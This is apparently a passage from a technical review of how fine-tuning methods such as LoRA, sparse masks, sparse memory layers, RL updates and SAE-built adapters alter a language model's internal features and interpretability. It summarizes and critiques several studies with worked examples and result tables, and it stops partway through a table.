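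Shuttleworth and colleagues computed this decomposition before and after fine-tuning. For each of the ten leading output directions in the new matrix, they found the highest cosine similarity with any original output direction. If that similarity fell below a chosen threshold, they called the new direction an intruder dimension. A vector can have low similarity to every member of a complete set of perpendicular directions, because in n dimensions the highest similarity can be as low as 1/√n, which is about 0.02 when n is 2,304.

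They studied RoBERTa-base, an older language model, on six classification tasks, and versions of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics or code. LoRA produced intruder dimensions in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even at loose thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. At rank 2,048, the LoRA model trained on mathematics resembled a fully fine-tuned one. *VeFA* (2025) also reports intruder dimensions in a larger RoBERTa, and reports that a large share of a layer's update can lie in those directions even when the layer has only a moderate number of them.

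To find out what the intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by λ, where λ = 1 leaves the intruder unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on text like its original training data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the new task, followed by the percentage change in the forgetting caused by fine-tuning.

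| Fine-tune | Rank | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −0.6 / −45.0 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −6.6 / −40.4 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | +1.8 / −25.2 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −0.6 / −24.4 | −1.6 / −37.5 |

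Moderately shrinking the intruders undid much of the forgetting with little harm to the new task. When the researchers shrank original singular vectors of similar strength as a control, forgetting got worse, so the benefit depends on which strong directions are shrunk. They conclude that intruders cause forgetting and that the new task doesn't need them to be large. The second claim is too strong for low ranks. At rank 16, the mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3, and at rank 1, the MultiNLI model lost 18.7% at λ = 0.1. When an adapter has few directions available, the intruder apparently holds much of the new skill.

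After fine-tuning on one task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even at the same accuracy on the new task, although high learning rates could reverse this. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. In this setting, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors with large singular values that are unlike any in the pretrained weights.

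This experiment is more relevant to interpretability than ordinary forgetting scores are. The researchers trained a new classification head for the task before each test, so a mismatch between an old head and the new model can't explain the decline. The information had become harder to read from the model's representation, much as when a newly trained probe fails. But the researchers did not examine individual features, and a singular vector of a weight matrix is not a feature. An intruder is a strong new output direction, so it probably disturbs many dictionary directions at once. Running a frozen SAE on the same fine-tuned model with its intruders at full strength and at half strength would test this.

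### When intruders appear

Intruders arise because a low-rank update has to concentrate its change in a few directions. If an update of size 8 is spread evenly over all 2,304 directions, each singular value is 8/√2304, or about 0.17. Over 16 directions, each is 2, and at rank 1 the single value is 8. A direction with such a large singular value can rank among the leading directions of the matrix.

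Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong it has to be. For a square matrix with p singular values, their formula reduces to

θ = 1/φ, where φ = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a point just above the largest singular value. If the adapter's own largest singular value, including the scaling α/r, exceeds θ, the formula predicts an intruder. When nearly all the σᵢ are far below the largest, φ is close to 1/z and the adapter has to be about as strong as the strongest direction in the matrix. When many of them crowd near the top, a weaker adapter is enough. The derivation assumes that the adapter's directions are random relative to the original ones. In 22 of 24 trained adapters the intruders arrived early, typically at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

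Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, raising and lowering each adapter's strength to find the threshold at which intruders appeared. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the true threshold in 82% of layers. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all of its layers would have scored 83%, but that guess requires measuring the thresholds first and gives every layer in an adapter the same value. The formula can distinguish between layers. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranks the layer with intruders as more at risk 89% of the time on average.

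At rank 256 and normal strength, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted layers of Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% of those in the Qwen and Llama models, and none of those in OLMo-2-7B. Doubling the Mistral adapter's strength raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 9.7 to 9,092. With a rank-16 adapter at four times its normal strength, OLMo-2's perplexity was only 7.5. LoRA therefore doesn't always produce intruders, and a developer can estimate the risk from one SVD of each weight matrix.

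When Xie and Alanwar made equal-sized changes to different layers, the layers past their predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as the layers below it. Limiting each layer's adapter according to its threshold cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that scaling α with the rank (α = 2r) gave fewer intruders and less forgetting than fixing α at 8, at about the same accuracy. They also sharply reduced the number of leading intruders by setting all of A's singular values to one, freezing A, and training only B.

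Choosing a lower rank is a poor substitute for these measures. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that the gradients of LoRA's matrices had an effective rank (a measure of how many directions a matrix really uses) close to 1, whatever the chosen rank. Ranks from 1 to 32 caused nearly the same forgetting when successive tasks used almost perpendicular directions, and on real benchmarks forgetting varied by only 10% to 19% across ranks. This doesn't quite match the six-task RoBERTa experiment, where low ranks did worse, but a lower rank didn't protect the model in either case.

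### What LoRA adds to Gemma-2-9B's activations

Prasanth K (2026) examined features directly in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. He fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, adapting the four attention matrices in each layer. He then ran the original and adapted models on the same 2,000 texts and computed the differences between their activations at six layers. He trained 24 SAEs on these differences, one for each combination of rank and layer, and compared their dictionaries with Google's published dictionary for the original model.

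For each new direction, Prasanth K found the highest cosine similarity with any of Google's 16,384 directions. The average was about 0.071 at every rank. The main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries lay at an average angle of about 74°. When Google's SAE reconstructed the differences, its error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference itself in all 24 cases. The new SAEs had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on fresh texts. He concludes that LoRA's changes lie largely outside the features in the original dictionary, and that safety audits using that dictionary may miss them.

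The geometric evidence is weaker than it looks because both results are close to chance. Prasanth K compares 0.071 with an expected value of zero, but that is the expected value for a single random pair. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions averages about 0.067, and two random subspaces of 256 dimensions would lie at about 77°. The results might mean that LoRA uses unfamiliar directions, or that many of the new latents never learned anything. A latent that never fires receives no gradient and keeps its random starting direction, and the comparison included all 16,384 latents of each new SAE. The median best match was 0.066, almost exactly the chance value. The study also did not compare two SAEs trained separately on the original model, which Prasanth K acknowledges as a priority for future work. Paulo and Belrose found with Llama 3 8B that such SAEs often learn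 different features too.

The reconstruction may also have failed because the SAE is nonlinear and Google trained it on whole activations, not on differences between two models' activations. It may handle such differences badly even if they consist entirely of familiar features. If fine-tuning weakens a feature from 6 to 5, the difference is −1 times the feature's direction, which its latent can't represent because latents can't be negative. If fine-tuning strengthens the feature from 5 to 6, the difference is only one unit long and may fall below the latent's threshold. Comparing the frozen SAE's codes for the two models' whole activations would avoid this problem.

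The effect of rank is hard to judge for the same reason. Alignment with the dictionary barely varied with rank, but scores near chance have little room to vary. For the differences at layer 38, the number of active latents per token rose from 30 at rank 4 to 42 at rank 32. CKA between the original and adapted models is more direct evidence. At layer 18 it fell from 0.987 at rank 4 to 0.960 at rank 32, so the higher rank changed the middle of the network somewhat more. At layer 38 it rose from 0.938 to 0.950. All the adapters came from a single random seed. Although their training loss had roughly halved, they gave the same outputs as the original model on test prompts, so Prasanth K couldn't check whether the new directions influence behaviour.

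### Reading a rank-1 adapter

Even if an adapter disturbs old features, researchers might be able to interpret the adapter itself. A rank-1 adapter produces a single number, a·x, for each matrix and token, which they can treat like a neuron's activation.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The adapters covered all seven large matrices in every layer, producing 448 numbers per token, and together had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

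| Test | Original | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between 50% and 60% is three problems. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning more systematically, at ranks from 1 to 512.

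To label the 448 numbers, Ward and colleagues had a language model study the texts on which each was largest. One was largest on the word "Wait", with which reasoning models often begin to reconsider, and another on the numerals that mark positions in the names of molecules. The language model judged that 22% of the 448 numbers responded cleanly to one thing, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the original model. An SAE trained on all 448 numbers together had roughly 2,000 features, of which 62% were judged clean. The parts of the rank-one adapter were therefore about as easy to read as neurons, but there were few enough of them that an SAE could cover the whole update with little compute.

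These labels describe when the adapter acts, which A determines, but not what B then does to the model. Ward and colleagues tried adding the adapter's output directions to see their effect, but the results were inconclusive. Effects were visible only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to backtrack repeatedly in its reasoning. Switching off parts of the adapter was more informative. With the attention parts off, the adapted model still beat the original, but with the feed-forward parts off, it fell below the original on one of the three tests. Ward and colleagues did not test whether the original model's features had survived.

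### Taking the adapter out again

If the developer stores B and A separately, switching off the adapter restores the original weights exactly, so the old dictionary, probes and circuits apply again. Hu and colleagues note that even after merging the adapter into the weights, one can recover W₀ by subtracting BA, apart from rounding errors. To restore the old model after full fine-tuning, the developer has to keep a complete copy of it, which takes more storage than B and A.

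This guarantee weakens when a second adapter is trained on top of the first, because subtracting the first then leaves a combination that nobody has trained or tested. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate adapters for separate tasks instead of merging them. Other methods keep a single model but force each new adapter to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

A low-rank update also takes little compute to check before use. For a matrix that writes directly to the residual stream, a researcher can multiply the anchor SAE's encoder rows by each column of B. At rank 16, with 16,384 latents, this gives 262,144 numbers, each measuring how far one column pushes one latent's score. The calculation leaves out the update's effects through later layers, so it can identify features at risk but can't show that the others are safe. The low-rank form doesn't by itself keep features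 unchanged while the adapter is switched on.

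## Limiting the update to a few weights

LoRA limits the directions in which a weight matrix can change, but once merged it usually alters every entry of the matrix. A developer can instead train a chosen few weights and leave the rest exactly as they were. The choice takes the form of a mask m, which has a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every weight that may not. A step of gradient descent becomes

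θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where η is the learning rate, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose the activation (2.6, 0.8) in the Arabic footnote example came from the input (2, 1) and a weight matrix with rows (1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.2). Let the gradient have rows (0.5, 0.25) and (−2, −1), and let η be 0.1. An ordinary step would change all four weights. If a mask allows only the weight with the largest gradient in magnitude to change, the 0.3 becomes 0.5 and the other three weights stay the same. The activation becomes (2.6, 1.2).

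With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, a weight can keep changing even when its gradient is masked to zero, because AdamW carries over momentum from earlier steps and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. To freeze the weight completely, the developer has to mask AdamW's whole update, not only the gradient.

A sparse update leaves the model as dense as before, whereas researchers train weight-sparse transformers to have few connections from the start.

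### Choosing the weights

Diff pruning, a method from 2020, learns the mask. It writes the change to weight i as zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the size of the change and zᵢ is a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). Training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of open gates. Like the count of active latents in an SAE, that number has zero gradient almost everywhere, so diff pruning makes the gates random during training and penalizes each gate's probability of being open. The finished update takes little storage, but learning it takes more memory than ordinary fine-tuning because every weight needs a gate as well as a trainable change.

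Fisher masks, which followed in 2021, use a score computed before training:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The developer trains the weights with the highest Fisher scores. The score averages squared gradients so that gradients from different examples don't cancel. If a weight's gradient is 0.3 on one example and −0.3 on another, the average gradient is zero, but the Fisher score is 0.09, which shows that the weight affects the output. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method for reducing forgetting, computes the same score on old tasks but penalizes changes to the weights that score highest.

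A developer can also fine-tune the whole model once, see which weights moved most, reset the model and train only those weights. This takes an extra full fine-tuning run.

Work since 2025 has mostly changed what the mask depends on. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds masks from the pretrained weights alone. It approximates each weight matrix by its strongest singular directions and calls the largest entries of the approximation principal weights. In reinforcement learning on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, training only the principal half gave the slowest progress. Training the non-principal weights together with those of small magnitude followed the unmasked run more closely than any other mask, including a random one with the same sparsity in each layer, but that mask still trained about 70% of the weights. Other methods draw a new mask for every batch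 or take the mask from a traced circuit. Gradient routing also uses masks, varying them between training examples to keep skills in separate parts of a network.

### One weight, many features

Whichever rule the developer uses, weights don't correspond one-to-one with features, so changing a single weight can alter several features. In the masked step above, changing one weight shifted the activation by (0, 0.4), the same shift that altered both the citation and the Arabic latents in the LoRA example. Changing one weight is a rank-one update whose output direction is a single neuron. That direction overlaps with dictionary directions about as much as a random one does, so the estimate for a rank-one adapter also applies here.

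Changing one feature alone takes more weights, and can take every weight in the matrix. To raise the Arabic latent by 0.5 without changing the citation latent, the activation has to move along the Arabic direction, by (0.3, 0.4). That requires changes in both rows of the matrix, for instance adding 0.15 to the 1 and 0.2 to the 0.3. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature direction with no zero coordinates needs at least one changed weight in each of 2,304 rows. If the change should also respond to an input feature with no zero coordinates, all 5,308,416 entries of the matrix have to change.

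Conversely, changing only the diagonal of that matrix alters 0.04% of its entries, but the update has full rank and can move the output in any direction. So the fraction of weights changed doesn't by itself limit how many features an update affects. It would be a better guide if the model stored each feature in a single neuron, but superposition generally prevents this.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

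One way to limit an update to a few weights is to give the model weights that it uses only on particular inputs. A memory layer is a large table of keys and values. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the keys that match it best, and outputs a weighted sum of their values. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which such a table replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 of 22. The table had a million rows, and for each token the layer read 32 of them in each of four attention-like heads.

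Even so, training every row that a batch reads causes forgetting, because some rows serve general purposes such as syntax. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the rows with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

score(i) = (c(i) / C) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads row i, C is the batch's total number of reads, and bᵢ is how many of the B background batches read the row at least once. The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. A row that accounts for 5% of the current reads and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.05 × log(1001/10), or about 0.23. A row that accounts for 10% of the reads but appears in 999 background batches scores about 0.0001. Training changes only the values in the t highest-scoring rows, while the keys and the rest of the model stay frozen.

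Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with t = 500, and measured forgetting on a different question set, NaturalQuestions. The score on that set fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. When they trained on a stream of Wikipedia passages instead, all three methods reached the same target performance, and sparse memory again caused much less forgetting.

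Sparse memory used plain gradient descent (SGD) while the other two methods used AdamW, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. With AdamW for all three, sparse memory still forgot less. With SGD for all three, full fine-tuning reached at most 0.65 on the new facts and LoRA 0.58, against more than 0.7 for sparse memory, and at those settings their scores on NaturalQuestions fell to 0.01 and 0.09. When rows were ranked by raw read counts instead, the model learned about as much at t = 500 but forgot more.

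A single fact takes up many rows of the table. Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 rows that the model read both for the question and for every paraphrase of the fact. In their examples, the model could answer the question only after training updated at least 25 to 100 rows. Each row holds 1,024 weights, so 25 rows hold 25,600.

Most models have no memory layers, so a developer has to insert them first. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about 494 million parameters. They put a table of 16,384 rows into each of three layers, either in place of the feed-forward part or alongside it. They then trained the new parts, about 52 million parameters, for two passes over 50,000 chat responses before training on the actual task. Adding the tables alongside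 the feed-forward parts made the model 10.5% larger, while replacing those parts made it only 2.6% larger but did lasting damage to the model.

The task was MedMCQA, a set of four-choice medical exam questions. Each batch could change 512 rows (3.125%) of each table. Each step could therefore update 3 × 512 × 896 values, or about 1.38 million, compared with roughly 9 million for LoRA. Besides TF-IDF, Gupta and colleagues tried a rule based on KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), which favours rows that take a larger share of the batch's reads than of the background's. In the variants marked "scaled", training could also adjust how strongly each memory layer contributed.

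| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Added memory, scaled, KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Added memory, scaled, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| Replacement memory, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| Replacement memory, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |
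| LoRA, rank 16 | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

With added memory and the KL rule, the model forgot almost nothing, but it gained 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 test questions, so the gain is modest. The model learned almost nothing with Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule and no scaling. Gupta and colleagues didn't stop LoRA at a gain of 2.5 points to measure how much it had forgotten, so some of the difference in forgetting may reflect how much each method learned. They also didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of the preliminary chat training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), which also tests the KL rule, reports minimal forgetting for sparse updates and severe losses in mathematical reasoning after full fine-tuning.

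The 3.125% applies to a single step. Three passes over 60,000 examples in batches of 16 take 11,250 steps, which select each row about 350 times on average. By the end, training may have changed most of the 44 million values in the tables.

Both teams measured forgetting but not features, though the design offers a guarantee that LoRA lacks. In Lin and colleagues' model, nothing before layer 12 changes, so an SAE or probe on an earlier layer would give exactly the same results after fine-tuning. At layer 12, a token that reads none of the altered rows gets exactly the same output as before, although in later layers attention can bring in changes from other tokens. Counting how many tokens in ordinary text avoid the altered rows would be easy, and more useful to an interpretability researcher than another forgetting score. The guarantee applies only once the memory layers are in place, so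 after an insertion like Gupta and colleagues', researchers would first have to recheck the dictionaries for the later layers.

### Updates that look sparse without a mask

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a language model by scoring its answers and making the good ones more likely, apparently produces sparse updates without any mask. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after RL, across seven algorithms, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

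The changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix, and in the four models checked, the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. So these updates are much closer to the diagonal example above than to LoRA's low-rank updates. Two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained again from the start, using a mask to update only the weights that had changed in the first run. The masked runs scored slightly higher than the originals, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% for one algorithm and 72.2% against 69.8% for another. Over 90% of the final weights matched those of the unmasked run to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The match to within 0.0001 is limited evidence that the two runs reached the same weights, because many weights in the model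 before training would probably match that closely too. At the learning rate they used, a weight would need roughly 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and this tolerance also inflates the share of unchanged weights they reported. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, that share drops from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another. Zhu and colleagues, who used a tolerance that scales with each weight's size, found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL still left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, though the shares were lower.

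Rounding is a more serious challenge, because models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change to a weight w is lost to rounding if it is smaller than about |w|/256. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights of Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in absolute value, and most single-step updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, so even an update at the top of that range would have to repeat about 40 times before the BF16 value changed. Trainers normally keep a more precise copy of the weights, where these small updates add up. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at every step, but about 99% of the BF16 values stay the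 same.

The apparent sparsity therefore depends on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured updates to a model with 30 billion parameters and found that 97.6% of values stayed the same from step to step in FP16, which is more precise than BF16, and 99.9% did in the coarser FP8. The sparsity was weak in 32-bit numbers. Rounding may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues saw almost no change in the layer-normalization weights, which are often much larger than other weights and so need larger updates before their stored values change.

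Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their RL training in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically, but with no sparsity in their updates. Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding hides small changes but doesn't determine where the large ones fall. In one layer, five RL runs on different data had overlaps of 0.55 to 0.60 between their changed weights, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When they rotated a layer's weights in a way that preserved the model's outputs, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance in that layer. RL does seem to favour certain weights, but most of the unchanged weights stay the same because of low precision.

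Sparse updates also occur outside RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found 91.2% of weights unchanged after supervised training on a model's own correct answers, but only about 7% unchanged after preference training on data unlike the model's own output. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account of forgetting. On a small image task, they could predict forgetting almost perfectly from how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction). The total change in the weights (0.34) and the change in the activations (0.52 to 0.55) were poor predictors.

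That last figure is the closest any of these RL studies comes to measuring features. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded weights and task scores, and Zhu and colleagues also recorded the weights' singular directions. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the total distance activations moved, which doesn't show which features changed. If activation change predicts forgetting poorly, as their result suggests, a low forgetting score is weak evidence that activations have stayed the same.

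### Training only a circuit

A mask based on a circuit at least starts from something researchers have interpreted. The usual way to find one is attribution patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, and estimates how much the answer would change if a component's output on one prompt replaced its output on the other. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, give the estimate for a connection from component u to component v as

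s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x′_u are u's outputs on the two prompts, and L is a measure of the answer.

These scores apply to connections, so they don't directly identify which weights to include in a mask. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model to refuse selected requests, solves this by scoring only connections that start at a neuron in a feed-forward layer. Each selected neuron then corresponds to one column of the layer's output matrix. A column is a better unit to edit than a scattered set of weights because it can point along any feature direction and affects the output only when its neuron is active. But if the neuron is polysemantic, the edit will also take effect on unrelated inputs.

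*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts Llama models to languages with little training data by training only the attention heads in a traced circuit and the layer-normalization weights, about 2.4% of all parameters. The normalization weights are few, but they rescale every coordinate of the activation for every token, so they can alter every feature in the dictionary.

To show that the circuit matters, researchers need to compare it with a random mask of the same size. Seth and colleagues made this comparison for fine-tuning and found no clear advantage for the circuit. A model can often learn a task through many different subsets of its weights, so a random mask may work about as well. The comparison would be most informative for small circuits, which overlap less with a random mask. By default, Seth and colleagues use circuits that keep 70% of the model's components, and a random mask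 of that size would contain about 70% of the circuit.

The mask also depends on how the researcher traced the circuit. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on GPT-2 Small for a task whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The best method recovered two thirds of the known attention heads. Another, contextual decomposition, recovered none, although the components it picked reproduced the behaviour well. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* selects its heads with a version of contextual decomposition. In a separate experiment, Seth and colleagues isolated a refusal circuit that accounted for 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned towards complying with the harmful requests, so refusal evidently relied on the rest of the network too.

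Circuits can also change during training. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) identifies circuits for five mathematical tasks at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning of Pythia-1.4B. The circuits reproduced the model's behaviour well throughout, but their components and connections changed between checkpoints. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also warns that fine-tuning can make an earlier circuit diagram outdated. A developer who reuses the first circuit's mask for a second fine-tune may therefore be training the wrong components.

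Training only the circuit may be the wrong way to keep a model readable, because it concentrates the changes in the one part that researchers have explained. The opposite mask would freeze the known circuits and train everything else. Frozen heads would still receive altered inputs, so their behaviour could change, but their weights would still match the circuit diagram. None of these circuit studies tests the opposite mask or checks whether the dictionary features outside the trained components are preserved.

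## Building an adapter from known feature directions

A mask limits which weights can change, but training still determines the directions in which they push the activations. A developer with a labelled dictionary can choose those directions in advance. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a method called SAILS to initialize a LoRA adapter from SAE directions. They then train models to refuse harmful requests while remaining helpful otherwise.

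### How SAILS chooses its directions

The developer runs a frozen SAE on a set of safe responses and a set of unsafe ones. For each latent i, the developer computes

Δᵢ = |average of zᵢ on safe responses − average of zᵢ on unsafe responses|

and keeps the latents with the largest differences. The next step collects their decoder directions and reduces them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation among many vectors. Wang, Ma and colleagues keep enough to cover 80% of it. A QR decomposition then produces perpendicular unit vectors for the chosen subspace, which form the columns of a matrix U, and another set for everything outside it. PCA's directions are already perpendicular, so the second set is QR's main contribution.

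Ordinary LoRA starts B at zero. SAILS starts it at 0.1 times the first r columns of U, with r = 16 in the main experiments. The published algorithm gives no starting value for A, which would have to be zero for the model to begin unchanged.

The PCA step makes the adapter harder to interpret. Suppose the selected latents are the two from the Arabic footnote example, with directions (1, 0) for citations and (0.6, 0.8) for Arabic text. If PCA doesn't subtract the mean first, its leading direction is about (0.89, 0.45), which captures exactly 80% of their total squared length. SAILS would keep only that direction. It lies halfway between the two features, so an adapter that writes along it can't raise one feature without raising the other.

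With real dictionaries the mixing is much worse. The settings include a "top feature percentage" of 30%, which would be about 4,900 latents if it refers to the whole dictionary of 16,384. That many directions would normally span all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. If the directions were random, the 16 leading components would cover only about 2% of their variation. Directions in real dictionaries are less evenly spread than random ones, but 16 columns still can't correspond one-to-one with thousands of labelled features.

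Wang, Ma and colleagues list example features with labels such as "Data privacy and user consent" and "Legal considerations and regulations". To test whether such features affect safety, they multiplied the activations of 50 selected latents by 2.5, and the toxicity of Gemma-2-2B's responses fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Suppressing the latents raised toxicity. This is reasonable evidence that the features affect safety, though the researchers didn't try 50 randomly chosen latents for comparison.

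### What the recovery theorems prove

Wang, Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for using an SAE. They model an activation as h = Ws + ξ, where s holds the strengths of N concepts, the columns of W are the concepts' true directions, and ξ is noise. On average, r of these concepts differ between safe and unsafe responses, and the others don't differ at all. The directions of those r concepts span the true safety subspace S. If a method returns an estimate Ŝ, its error is

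E = ‖P_Ŝ − P_S‖

where P_S is the matrix that projects onto S, and ‖·‖ is the same measure of size as in the CKA formula.

Their first theorem concerns a rival method that subtracts the average unsafe activation from the average safe one and returns that single vector. Its error is exactly √(r − 1), however much data it has. The second theorem bounds the error of the SAE method:

E ≤ 2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

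Here ν is an upper limit on the distance between a selected decoder direction and the true direction of its concept. σ₀ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of true directions, and it is small when those directions nearly duplicate one another. The third theorem combines the two results to show that, with a small enough ν, the SAE method's error falls below any chosen target, while the comparison method's error stays at √(r − 1), or 3.87 at r = 16.

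The rival's error comes entirely from returning too few directions. For a k-dimensional estimate inside S, the definition gives E² = k + r − 2k = r − k, which is r − 1 for one direction and 0 for r directions. Under the theorem's assumptions, the rival's single vector lies inside S, so superposition adds no error.

One could also estimate 16 directions without an SAE by sorting the responses into 16 kinds of harmful request and computing a mean difference for each kind. If the kinds involve sufficiently different mixtures of the safety concepts, and the other concepts still average out, the 16 vectors span S and the error is zero. Real data would be noisier. In general, a 16-dimensional estimate has E² = 32(1 − c), where c is the share of S that it captures, so its error is lower than the single vector's if c exceeds 0.53. Sixteen directions that capture none of S would have an error of 5.66,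 which is worse than that of one correct direction.

Some existing methods find several directions without an SAE. *SaLoRA* (2025) takes the leading singular vectors of a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. These vectors may include content unrelated to safety, but the √(r − 1) floor doesn't apply to them.

The SAE's bound is also hard to satisfy. Even if the true directions are all perpendicular, so that σ₀ = 1, the bound drops below 3.87 only when ν is below 0.165. Every selected decoder direction would then need a cosine similarity of at least 0.986 with its true concept. Nobody can check this in a real model because the true directions are unknown. Good reconstruction isn't evidence of such close alignment either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs still performed strongly when each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its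 random starting direction.

The theorems also assume that each concept has its own latent, with little cross-talk between latents. Two results make this doubtful. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data shared only 30% of their features. In a SAILS experiment, a dictionary four times as wide lowered the safety rate from 96.8% to 94.6%. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that the wider SAE had split concepts among several latents, which would violate the assumption.

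### Results on three models

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained base models on 11,532 conversations in which an assistant stayed safe under provocation, mixed with 2,883 ordinary instructions. Another language model rated responses to new provocations from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as safe. The table gives the safety rate and a capability score based on five general benchmarks. They caution that the capability scores in the first two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest.

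| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
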